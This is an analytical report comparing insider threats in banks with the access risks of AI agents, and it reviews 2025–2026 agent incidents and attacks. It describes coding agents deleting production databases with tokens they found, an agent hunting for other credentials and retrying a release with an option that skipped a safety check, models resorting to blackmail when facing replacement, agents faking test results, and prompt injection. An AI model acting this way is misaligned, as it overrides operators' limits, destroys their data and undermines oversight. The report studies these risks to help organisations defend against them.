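In the most expensive case in the banking study, a currency trader lost an investment bank more than $600 million between 1997 and early 2002 while appearing to be one of its stars. The trader had studied some computer science and written much of the software the bank used to record, confirm and audit trades. As the fraud went on, the trader kept changing the software to create new ways of hiding losses. Randazzo and colleagues report that auditors became suspicious, but that they answered to the trader's supervisor, who told them to stop raising concerns in case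 the trader quit.

A currency trader's job is high-stakes by any standard, and the bank did not mistake it for a harmless one. But the job title didn't show that this trader could also rewrite the checks on trading. An internal coding agent can be in a similar position if it can edit the tests that its own code has to pass or the program that logs its actions. Its register entry might describe both kinds of edit as "tidying code".

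The trader Jérôme Kerviel had worked among the people who ran his bank's controls, though he never wrote the controls himself. He joined the French bank Société Générale in 2000, in the offices that process and check traders' deals, then became a trading assistant and, in 2005, a trader. His new desk was supposed to take little risk by offsetting each purchase with a matching sale. Kerviel instead made larger and larger one-way bets on European share indices and entered fictitious trades to make them look balanced. By January 2008 the bets had reached about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. The bank sold them off over three days in a falling market and announced a loss of €4.9 billion.

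Within days of announcing the loss, Société Générale published an explanation that relied much more on Kerviel's knowledge than on the back-office permissions he is often said to have kept after promotion. He chose types of fictitious trade that did not need immediate confirmation or a cash payment, and cancelled them before a check was due. The bank also alleged that he had used colleagues' access codes to cancel some trades and forged documents to justify others. Kerviel maintained that managers knew about the bets and tolerated them while they made money. A French court convicted him in 2010. In 2016 another court cut the damages from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own controls had been so poor.

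Access and knowledge need different remedies. A bank can cancel old permissions on the day someone changes jobs, and it can stop staff from using each other's codes. But it cannot make a new trader forget which trades the back office checks late, so its checks have to work even against someone who knows them. For example, it can confirm every trade with the other party or vary when it checks. Randazzo's team interviewed one insider who had avoided committing fraud at the ends of months and quarters, when audits were most likely.

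A company can erase an AI agent's stored notes when it moves the agent to another task, whereas Kerviel's employer could not erase his memory. But an agent can also learn in minutes what Kerviel took several years to learn. If the manual for the company's financial controls is on the wiki, the documentation assistant can read all of it without having worked in the back office.

### Permissions that outlast the job

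Many of the insiders in the sabotage cases still had access that should have ended. At the time of the attack, 43% of the insiders still had authorised access. In another 26% of cases, the employer had let the insider go without disabling their access. In the remaining 31%, the employer had disabled it and the insider found another way in, often through a shared account. Keeney and colleagues had information about shared passwords in 26 cases, and in 65% of those the employer had not changed them when someone left.

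Closing a person's named account can also leave open accounts that the person created under other names. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer at a retailer who created a remote-access token for an employee who did not exist. A month after being fired, the engineer called the IT department under the invented name and persuaded it to activate the token. Several months later, the engineer used the token to delete servers and mailboxes. The damage cost more than $200,000 and took 24 hours to repair.

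People who change jobs within a company are harder to handle than people who leave, because they still need some of their access. For the 2007 field study *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited several retail and investment banks and spent three weeks inside the security group of one of them. IT staff there joked that they could reconstruct someone's career from their permissions, since each transfer added some and hardly any took them away. In examples the banks gave, 50–90% of the people who could open a particular data store also had old access they no longer needed. Bank staff reported these figures for selected systems, so they are not an estimate for the whole industry.

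The same study describes how a harmless-looking permission becomes dangerous in a new job. A clerk who writes cheques gets promoted but keeps that permission to help out at busy times. The new job also lets the clerk edit and delete cheque records. Together, the two permissions form what bankers call a toxic combination, because the clerk can steal money and remove the evidence.

New employees can also get too much access on their first day. Managers rarely know exactly which permissions a job requires, so a common shortcut at the banks was to copy those of whoever in the department had the most. An engineer could do the same by setting up a new agent with the configuration of one that already works. The new agent would then start with permissions that the old one had accumulated over years.

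One of the banks had just finished reviewing access to applications important to its financial reporting. Employees first gave up the permissions they thought they did not need, and then their managers checked the rest. The review cut most employees' permissions by 30–50%. In the earlier accumulation model, an agent that gained 24 permissions a year and lost 40% of its total at each annual review would eventually have 60 permissions before each review and 36 after it.

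The review also removed permissions that people needed, because some descriptions were too vague for employees to recognise and some applications depended on others in ways that nobody had explained. The security staff could not tell how much safer the bank had become, since risk does not fall in proportion to the number of permissions removed. The organisation also kept changing during the review. One group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 structural changes in a few months, and the reviewers coped only by working from a snapshot.

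Banks have also tried assigning access by role, much as a company does when it tiers agents by job. One large retail bank spent two years defining 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications. At another firm, a team estimated that the existing applications implied more roles than the firm had employees. Sinclair and colleagues see value in roles but expect them to need constant updating. If 11,000 roles are barely enough to describe what bank employees can reach, three risk tiers based on job descriptions will hide a lot of variation.

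Access rules that are too strict can stop staff from doing their jobs and lead them to work around the rules. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* collects examples from several industries. At one refinery, someone had written the control room password on the door so that anybody could get in during a fire. Several hospitals let every clinician see every patient's records, because a wrong refusal could lead to a death. Staff who lack permissions may also share passwords, which gives them unrecorded access. These are anecdotes, mostly from people who could not speak publicly, but they suggest that a strict policy can leave an organisation with less control over who actually has access.

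Gardner and colleagues advise checking an employee's permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. This advice needs little adaptation for agents, which may even be easier to review. A bank employee may not know that clicking a green button opens a particular application, whereas an administrator can use an agent's logs to see every permission it has used in the last 90 days. The administrator still has to avoid removing a permission that the agent needs only at the end of the year.

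### Why most people with too much access do no harm

Known cases of serious abuse are few compared with the number of employees who appear to have access they don't need. CERT collected its 3,000 incidents over about twenty years, in a country with well over 100 million workers. Even if employers hid 99 cases for every one that became public, the great majority of people with unnecessary permissions would never have misused them. This supports the sceptic's view that wide access alone is a poor predictor of harm. Whether the same is true of agents depends on what keeps people from misusing their access.

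In 2015 the psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described a "critical path" to insider attacks. A person with certain vulnerabilities comes under stress, starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues, and gets a poor response from the organisation. The risk grows as these factors accumulate, but most people who experience one or two of them never carry out an attack. This research was not designed with AI agents in mind.

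A specific event, such as a dismissal or a dispute, had set off 92% of the sabotage cases, and revenge was at least part of the motive for 84% of the insiders. In 80% of cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, such as lateness, arguments or poor work. Fraud was harder to predict. Money motivated 81% of the banking insiders, but only 27% had drawn attention with their behaviour, or 39% of those for whom the researchers had information. One had been a well-paid top salesman with ten years of outstanding service. Even for sabotage, lateness is a poor warning sign, because many people who are late for work never sabotage anything.

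Little of this applies to an AI agent, which has no debts, does not get passed over for promotion and has no personal use for stolen money. In one Anthropic experiment, however, models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, so an agent may be able to have something that resembles a motive. Even so, a security team would probably learn little from monitoring its documentation assistant for signs of resentment.

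The restraints on people don't apply to agents either. Employees can lose their careers and reputations or go to prison. One banking insider told the researchers that knowing the consequences beforehand would have been enough to prevent the attack. An agent's restraint has to come from its training and from technical limits. The low rate of abuse among over-entitled bankers is therefore weak evidence that over-entitled agents will rarely abuse their access. Agents may be no worse, but their rate of misuse needs separate evidence.

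The organisation's response is the part of the critical path that carries over to AI agents. When auditors raised concerns about the currency trader, a manager told them to stop. A team that depends on an agent could just as easily dismiss a colleague's complaint about it, particularly if investigating would mean switching the agent off for a week.

### Treating agents as insiders

Security companies have started to call AI agents insiders. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not cover risks from companies' own AI agents, and quotes several security executives who consider this a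 serious gap. The head of security at SailPoint would count "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise" as insiders. An adviser at BeyondTrust warns that companies are giving agents broad and often permanent permissions, and that these agents could expose data without any person intending it.

Both companies sell software for managing access, so they have a commercial reason to widen the category. In recent survey figures from the same article, 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and for 41% the most serious insider incident had cost between $1 million and $10 million. The figures do not separate agents from people, and the executives do not say how many incidents agents caused.

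Calling an AI agent an insider makes sense as far as access goes. CERT's current definition of an insider includes people who do harm unintentionally. Sinclair and Smith also include people who misuse their access by accident, and distinguish them from opportunists and from those who set out to do damage. They argue that better access control would reduce the chances of harm from all three groups, though least reliably from a determined attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong database resembles the accidental group, and an organization can revoke its access without first deciding whether it has intentions.

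Lessons about old and shared accounts apply to agents for the same reason. When a project ends, someone has to cancel its agent's token, just as someone has to close a departing employee's account. Shared logins also make investigations harder. System logs helped to identify the insider in 74% of the banking incidents and 70% of the sabotage cases, but if twenty agents share the login "automation-service", a log that records only that name doesn't show which agent acted.

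In other respects an agent is a worse insider than a person, partly because it works much faster. The driving-licence fraud took five years to reach 1,000 licences, but an agent that issued one every 30 seconds would reach that number in under nine hours. Speed matters most when detection is slow, and customers noticed 35% of the banking incidents. If a customer complains after 30 days, a clerk who changes 40 records a day will have changed 1,200, while an agent that changes 4,000 a day will have changed 120,000. Christiano's k, which measures the delay in decisions rather than days, is therefore a hundred times larger for the agent.

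Copies of an agent can also fail together. If 100 employees each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a particular trick, on average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of one agent all respond in the same way, and the trick has a 1% chance of working on that agent, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. Real copies would not behave identically, since they see different conversations and their output is partly random, so the actual risk lies between these two cases. A company that sets an agent's tier based on a single copy will still miss this risk.

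Agents are also open to prompt injection, and people have a similar weakness. In one of the banking cases, an insider at a company that supplied card terminals pretended to be a distraught worker at a shop with a broken one, and help-desk staff at the credit card company handed over the login details. People like these staff, who had no bad intentions and believed the caller, are the closest human counterparts to an agent that follows a prompt injection, but studies that sort cases by the offender's motives provide little information about them.

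Companies have some advantages with agents that they lack with employees. They can test an agent on thousands of fake requests before giving it real access, run it on a machine with no access to production, and record everything it does. Gardner and colleagues spend several pages on the privacy law that limits how closely employers may monitor staff. An agent has no privacy to protect, though its logs may contain users' private data. The company can also remove and restore its permissions without causing offence. A company that used all of these advantages might have less to fear from an agent than from a clerk with the same access, even at 4,000 records a day.

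## Incidents in which agents did damage without an attacker

Between December 2025 and April 2026, AI agents working for companies' own staff did damage without an attacker in three incidents that reporters covered in detail. A coding agent deleted a small company's database, and another took down an Amazon tool for tracking cloud costs. At Meta, an agent gave bad advice that led an employee to expose private data to colleagues. The arguments afterwards were mostly about whether to blame the agent or the people who had set up its access.

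### PocketOS and the token for managing domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can try things without affecting customers. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a social media post, which heise online's *AI agent deletes data* summarises.

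The agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token it had found in an unrelated part of the company's files. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be deleted too. The documentation assistant described earlier could have reached a production database in the same way.

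The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane used a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) that he spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

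Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Railway had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Crane also wrote that nothing had warned PocketOS of the token's "blanket authority". The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), suggests that many people online blamed Crane instead.

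The most quoted part of Crane's post was the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model's explanation of its own action may not describe what led to that action. The deletion request is better evidence, because Railway confirmed it.

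Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side on the company's blog, agrees with Crane on most of the facts. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, covering all the customer's projects. Narrower scopes existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The easiest choice gave the token more access than the work required.

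If the domains belonged to the production project, a token limited to that project might still have been able to delete its database. Apart from those in a system meant for outside apps, the scopes Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works (in an account, a workspace or a project) rather than what it can do there. A token that could only change domains would have been safer.

Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that the company had recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. Accounts written before then are out of date on this point, and some records have not been updated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss".

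Railway's main fix was to delay deletions. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions that software requested through its API took effect immediately. Both now wait 48 hours, as do deletions of backups. The delay lowers an agent's stakes without reducing its access, because stakes depend on what people can still reverse. It works well for a missing database, which customers notice within minutes, but it wouldn't help if an agent changed the prices of old bookings, which somebody might discover a month later.

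### Kiro and the misconfigured role

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let it make changes to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The details come mainly from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), which cites four people familiar with the incident.

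Kiro, one of Amazon's AI tools, chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in this case.

The harm was small. Amazon said the interruption was brief, without giving its length, and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, in mainland China. It said no customer had contacted the company about it.

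Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. It did not dispute that AI tools were involved, but called this a coincidence.

These accounts mostly fit together, because the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro's plan led to the deletion that day. Each side has a reason to stress one part of this explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of a company target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. It is unclear whether an engineer approved the deletion or had switched off the authorisation requests. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without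 intervention", which would fit either possibility.

Amazon also disputes that there was a second incident in AWS. The Financial Times reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools, and three employees said an earlier one had involved Amazon Q Developer, Kiro's predecessor. Amazon first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. Too little is known about the event to count it as evidence.

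Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production and giving staff more training. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that peer review depends on the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. Amazon denies that job cuts have led to more outages. The changes mostly ensure that someone other than the agent and its operator looks at the plan, which would be an odd fix for a problem that had nothing to do with AI.

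Amazon's defence also supports judging agents by their access. If the misconfigured role was to blame, even an accurate description of Kiro's job would not have shown a reviewer how much damage the agent could do. The reviewer would have needed to see the role, which even the people responsible for it misunderstood.

### Meta and the advice on the forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The engineer expected a private answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for nearly two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added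 information from the company.

To play its part, the agent needed only to be able to read and post on the forum. According to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident*, it was the employee who widened permissions to the data, as the agent had advised. Even a careful review of the agent's own account would have found nothing alarming, but the agent's effective access included whatever its readers were able and willing to do on its advice.

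Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled". The data stayed inside the company, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited the access. That may have been luck, according to a source cited by Particle.news, since two hours was long enough for a curious employee to look around.

The agent posted without permission, but the post caused harm only because the advice was wrong and an employee followed it. News outlets gave an incomplete account when they blamed a "rogue" agent in their headlines, as did Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, who stressed the employee's role. A footer had identified the reply as automated, and the employee knew it came from a bot. Clayton said the employee could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

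Some later accounts don't mention the employee. In OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, a summary labelled as AI-generated, the agent "acted without approval, leading to unauthorized exposure" of the data. A reader would reasonably conclude that the agent itself had got past the access controls. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, quotes the head of a data security company, who said the incident is what happens "when you let agents loose on sensitive data". That company sells tools that restrict what data agents can use. Such tools might not have helped here, because the agent didn't need the sensitive data to give bad advice about it.

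Meta closed off the data, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a security review followed. Requiring the engineer to approve the text before the agent posts it would help only if the engineer noticed the mistake, and someone who asks an agent a question often doesn't know the answer.

In a similar incident the same month, an engineer at Amazon's online shop followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The documentation assistant could go wrong in much the same way. Amazon again called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have. It also said that this was the only one of several recent outages to involve AI tools, and that AI-written code played no part in any of them.

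An internal Amazon briefing note suggests a broader worry. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed changes made with generative AI as one factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed a reference to such changes before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding a problem or correcting a mistake. At least one retelling again left out the human: Claw Times (2026) wrote that the agent itself had "executed changes" to the site.

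### Anthropic's log and some later cases

Companies rarely publish their agents' mistakes, but Anthropic has published examples from an internal log of misbehaviour by Claude Code. They suggest that the PocketOS incident was not isolated. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database.

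Small ambiguities in requests caused trouble. An employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent deleted branches from the shared server, though the employee may have meant only local copies. Another employee wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Also, when a safety check blocked a software release, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

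Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, from agents that make honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to fit both descriptions. It used a token nobody had given it for the task, and if its own account is right, it thought the deletion would stay within staging. Understanding Railway's system better would have prevented only the second error.

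Anthropic published these examples while introducing a feature to prevent such actions, so it had a reason to choose vivid ones, although it was also describing failures of its own product. The feature uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. Anthropic reports that in a test on 52 real overeager actions by its internal agents, the second model let 17% through, or about nine. It had usually identified the danger but misread something the user said as permission. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The feature is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise skip approvals, but Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

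Similar accidents continued after PocketOS. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a developer's production database for a test version and destroyed it. This time the backups restored only part of the data. In September, an agent deleted files by mistake because it mishandled junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that points to another location, so a program that seems to be emptying one folder can delete the contents of another. In both accidents, as at PocketOS, the agent was wrong about where its action would take effect.

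Another widely reported case probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished second series of a Swedish reality show from the production company's server. Tom's Hardware carried the story abroad in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and that a backup had then failed. Amazon and TV4 both spoke of human error, but Amazon accepted that an agent had been involved in its own case, while TV4 found no AI involvement. Aftonbladet's sources could still be right, but for now the case doesn't belong in a count of agent incidents.

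### Whether a person or a script would have done the same

Amazon says the Kiro incident could have happened "with any developer tool or manual action". Meta similarly argues that a colleague could also have posted bad advice. This is a serious objection to treating these cases as evidence about AI agents, and other incidents support it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) notes that two months before the Kiro incident, a bug in ordinary automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. That was far worse than anything Kiro did. Meta has also exposed sensitive data to its own staff in an incident with no reported agent. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the company left records taken from employees' laptops, believed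 to include their keystrokes, open to anyone inside the company.

The objection is most convincing for Meta, because engineers often give each other wrong answers. The agent differed in that it posted without being asked. The objection is also fairly convincing for Kiro, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, although a person might have been more reluctant to rebuild a live service from scratch.

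Of these incidents, PocketOS is the one that access alone explains least well. A script for managing domains could have held the same token for years without doing anything else, because a script runs only the commands someone wrote. An engineer could have used the token to delete the volume, but would first have had to find it and work out the right request, which would have left time to reconsider. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between staging and production and that an agent often doesn't. Railway has an interest in making that argument, since its own system let the request through. People also confuse the two, which is partly why companies keep staging separate from production.

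So an agent can use access that would probably have stayed unused otherwise. That makes harm more likely, but the worst harm would be much the same whether a person, a script or an agent had the same token or role.

For that reason, the objection doesn't support assigning tiers by job. If anyone with Kiro's permissions could have caused the outage, Amazon should supervise Kiro at least as closely as it supervises a person with those permissions. Amazon already required a second approval for people, but the engineers did not apply that rule. The objection does count against being especially alarmed about AI. A company that narrows the permissions on its agents' tokens but leaves the same broad tokens in its scripts has fixed only part of the problem.

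### Access from the start and access gained later

The cases provide much better evidence of dangerous access from the day of approval than of drift.

| Case | What gave the agent its reach | Sign of change over time |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token with account-wide scope in the company's files | None reported |
| Kiro | The engineer's misconfigured role | Usual second approval missing |
| Meta | An employee who acted on its post | None reported |
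| Amazon's shop | An engineer who acted on its advice | The wiki had become outdated |
| Anthropic's log | Tokens and systems within reach of its users' machines | Some users add blanket permissions |

PocketOS is the clearest case of an agent having high-stakes access from the start. The token had account-wide scope from the day PocketOS created it, so the agent could delete the production database as soon as both the agent and the token were in place. Nobody had to add a permission, so a yearly review of new permissions would have missed the risk. Searching for stored tokens and checking what each could do would have found it.

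Kiro's case is harder to classify. Amazon has not explained how the role became too broad. Someone may have set it up wrongly at the start, or widened it for an old project and forgotten to narrow it again. The missing second approval may mean that engineers had grown used to trusting the tool, or it may have been a single lapse.

The usual definition of drift does not cover information going out of date, as the wiki at Amazon's shop did. The tool's permissions, users and model could all have stayed the same while the information it relied on became wrong. If tested when the wiki was new, the tool would have answered the same question correctly.

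The best sign of permission creep comes from Anthropic, though it is small in scale and not tied to a particular incident. Many Claude Code users tire of approving each command and create a standing rule that lets the agent run any command of a certain type. A rule allowing every Python script in effect allows almost everything, since a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A new Anthropic feature suspends such rules while it is running.

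Incident reports are also poorly suited to finding drift, because they describe what an agent could do on the day of the accident. To show that its access had grown, an investigator would need to know when the agent received each permission and what its reviewers believed at the time. The public accounts of these cases contain very little of this information, so they don't show how common drift is, and the shortage of examples is only weak evidence that drift is rare.

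The cases also do not all involve agents that a company would have labelled low-stakes. An organisation with any tiering system would probably have reviewed Kiro closely before letting it change a live AWS service. The agents at PocketOS and Meta are better examples of low-stakes agents, because a task in staging and a question on a forum both sound harmless.

### Cyera's 188 cases and the missing denominator

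The largest collection of such incidents so far is *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Halamish and Tokarev (2026) from the data security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and checked the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any attacker.

Deletion was the most common type, with 65 incidents, mostly caused by coding agents. Another 30 incidents involved disrupted services, and 19 involved lost money. In 23 more, the damage was hard to see, for example because an agent invented records or faked the results of software tests. These hidden failures may be the most worrying for a company that relies on undoing mistakes within a short period, because that period could end before anyone notices the damage.

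The collection has several weaknesses. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188, so some incidents presumably appear more than once. Three entries each describe a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, and they may be the same story under different names. The collection also lists some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier.

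Many of the incidents have little to do with a company's internal agents. The collection includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a cryptocurrency trader's agent that moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the trader's own wallets. Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in July as part of a series promoting its new product for controlling agents. This gives the company a reason to define damage broadly, though it doesn't make the individual incidents untrue.

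As with the studies of human insiders, even a perfect list of incidents would not give a rate without a count of the agents that caused none. The 188 listed incidents are equally consistent with very different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 organisations used agents during the period and that none had more than one incident. The rate would then be one incident for every 266 organisations, or about one for every 13 if only one incident in 20 became public. With 5 million organisations and every incident public, it would be one for every 26,600.

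Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases in the first eleven months of 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they plausibly link to the spread of coding agents. But if the number of agents and the number of incidents both grew tenfold, each agent would be as safe as before. Journalists and users may also have become more likely to report incidents once they were news.

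Publicity also depends on chance. PocketOS became famous because its founder's post got more than 6.8 million views. The public learned about Kiro because four people talked to a newspaper, and about Meta because someone shared internal documents. Companies have little reason to disclose an accident when they can restore the database from a backup in ten minutes, and a strong reason to keep quiet about a much worse one. The known cases could therefore be either more or less severe than the typical one.

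Amazon is unusually well placed to calculate an error rate for work done with AI tools. It closely tracks how many of its developers use them, and it has had a standard process for reviewing operational errors for more than two decades. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

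## Incidents in which attackers used an AI tool's access

An agent that almost never misuses its access can still be worth attacking, because an outsider who steals its keys can do whatever those keys allow. In 2025, thieves used the keys of a sales chat tool to copy data from many companies. A year later, attackers used an internal AI tool as a step in stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Security researchers have also found flaws in workplace assistants that could have let an attacker use an assistant's access just by sending it a message.

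### Drift and its customers' Salesforce records

Drift is a chat tool that companies use on their websites to talk to visitors and find likely buyers. According to The Record, companies typically connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records, to track their dealings with each customer. Drift talks mostly to outsiders, so it is not strictly an internal agent. But a reviewer who saw only "chats with website visitors" on a form could easily put it in the low tier, even though it had access to internal records.

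Drift connected to Salesforce using OAuth tokens, which let one online service act inside another without a password. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the tokens for every customer that had connected the two, so an attacker who broke into Salesloft could open the records of many of its customers.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, describes how, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used an AI tool's access to copy large amounts of data, including support cases and details of sales prospects. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The researchers think finding these credentials was the main aim.

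Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News later reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true number of victims probably lies between these figures, since the larger figure includes companies that lost nothing, and some companies that lost data may not have disclosed it.

One of the victims was the internet company Cloudflare, which used Salesforce for customer support. Cloudflare (2025) said most of the exposed information was contact details and basic support data, but some support messages could contain access tokens. Cloudflare searched the data and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Without that search, a thief who got in through a chat tool might have used a token from a support ticket to enter the account of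 a Cloudflare customer that had never used Drift.

Salesloft at first believed that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. The researchers then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the tool as potentially stolen. The email tokens did less damage because they worked only for accounts that a company had specifically connected to Drift. The attackers could not use them to read other employees' mail.

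Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This stopped further copying, but the attackers still had the data, so victims also had to find and replace any credentials in it. Larsen and colleagues recommended limiting how long each Salesforce session lasts, which would give attackers less time.

### Binance's internal AI tool

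The attackers spent about five months preparing the theft from Binance. In June 2026, they got an engineer to download a tampered developer tool. The engineer was on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets, which store its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and hid malicious software in the coding test.

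*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts the next steps, drawing on Binance's own report. On 20 October the attackers used the job-seeking engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to break into the computers of two wallet engineers. On one of those computers they found a token for deploying software. Nine days later they used the token to run a program that withdrew money from the wallets.

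The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance said it was repaying every customer whose funds the attackers had taken. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

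The published accounts of Binance's report leave out the AI tool's job and permissions, so readers cannot tell whether a reviewer would have called it low-stakes. It is also unclear whether the attackers tricked an AI model into helping them or used functions that the tool offered to any engineer. But the tool's effective access mattered. AsiaOne's source said that only a limited number of engineers could reach the wallets directly. That restriction was much weaker if attackers could use a tool available to other engineers to get into those few people's computers.

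Some coverage overstates the tool's role. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first says that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. In the article's later timeline, they use it only to reach the two developers' systems, and the theft itself depends on stolen credentials. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published hours after the theft, didn't mention the tool and gave only an engineer's laptop as the probable way in.

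*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. Segal told the newspaper that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and benefited from an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, but Segal's main advice was to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer).

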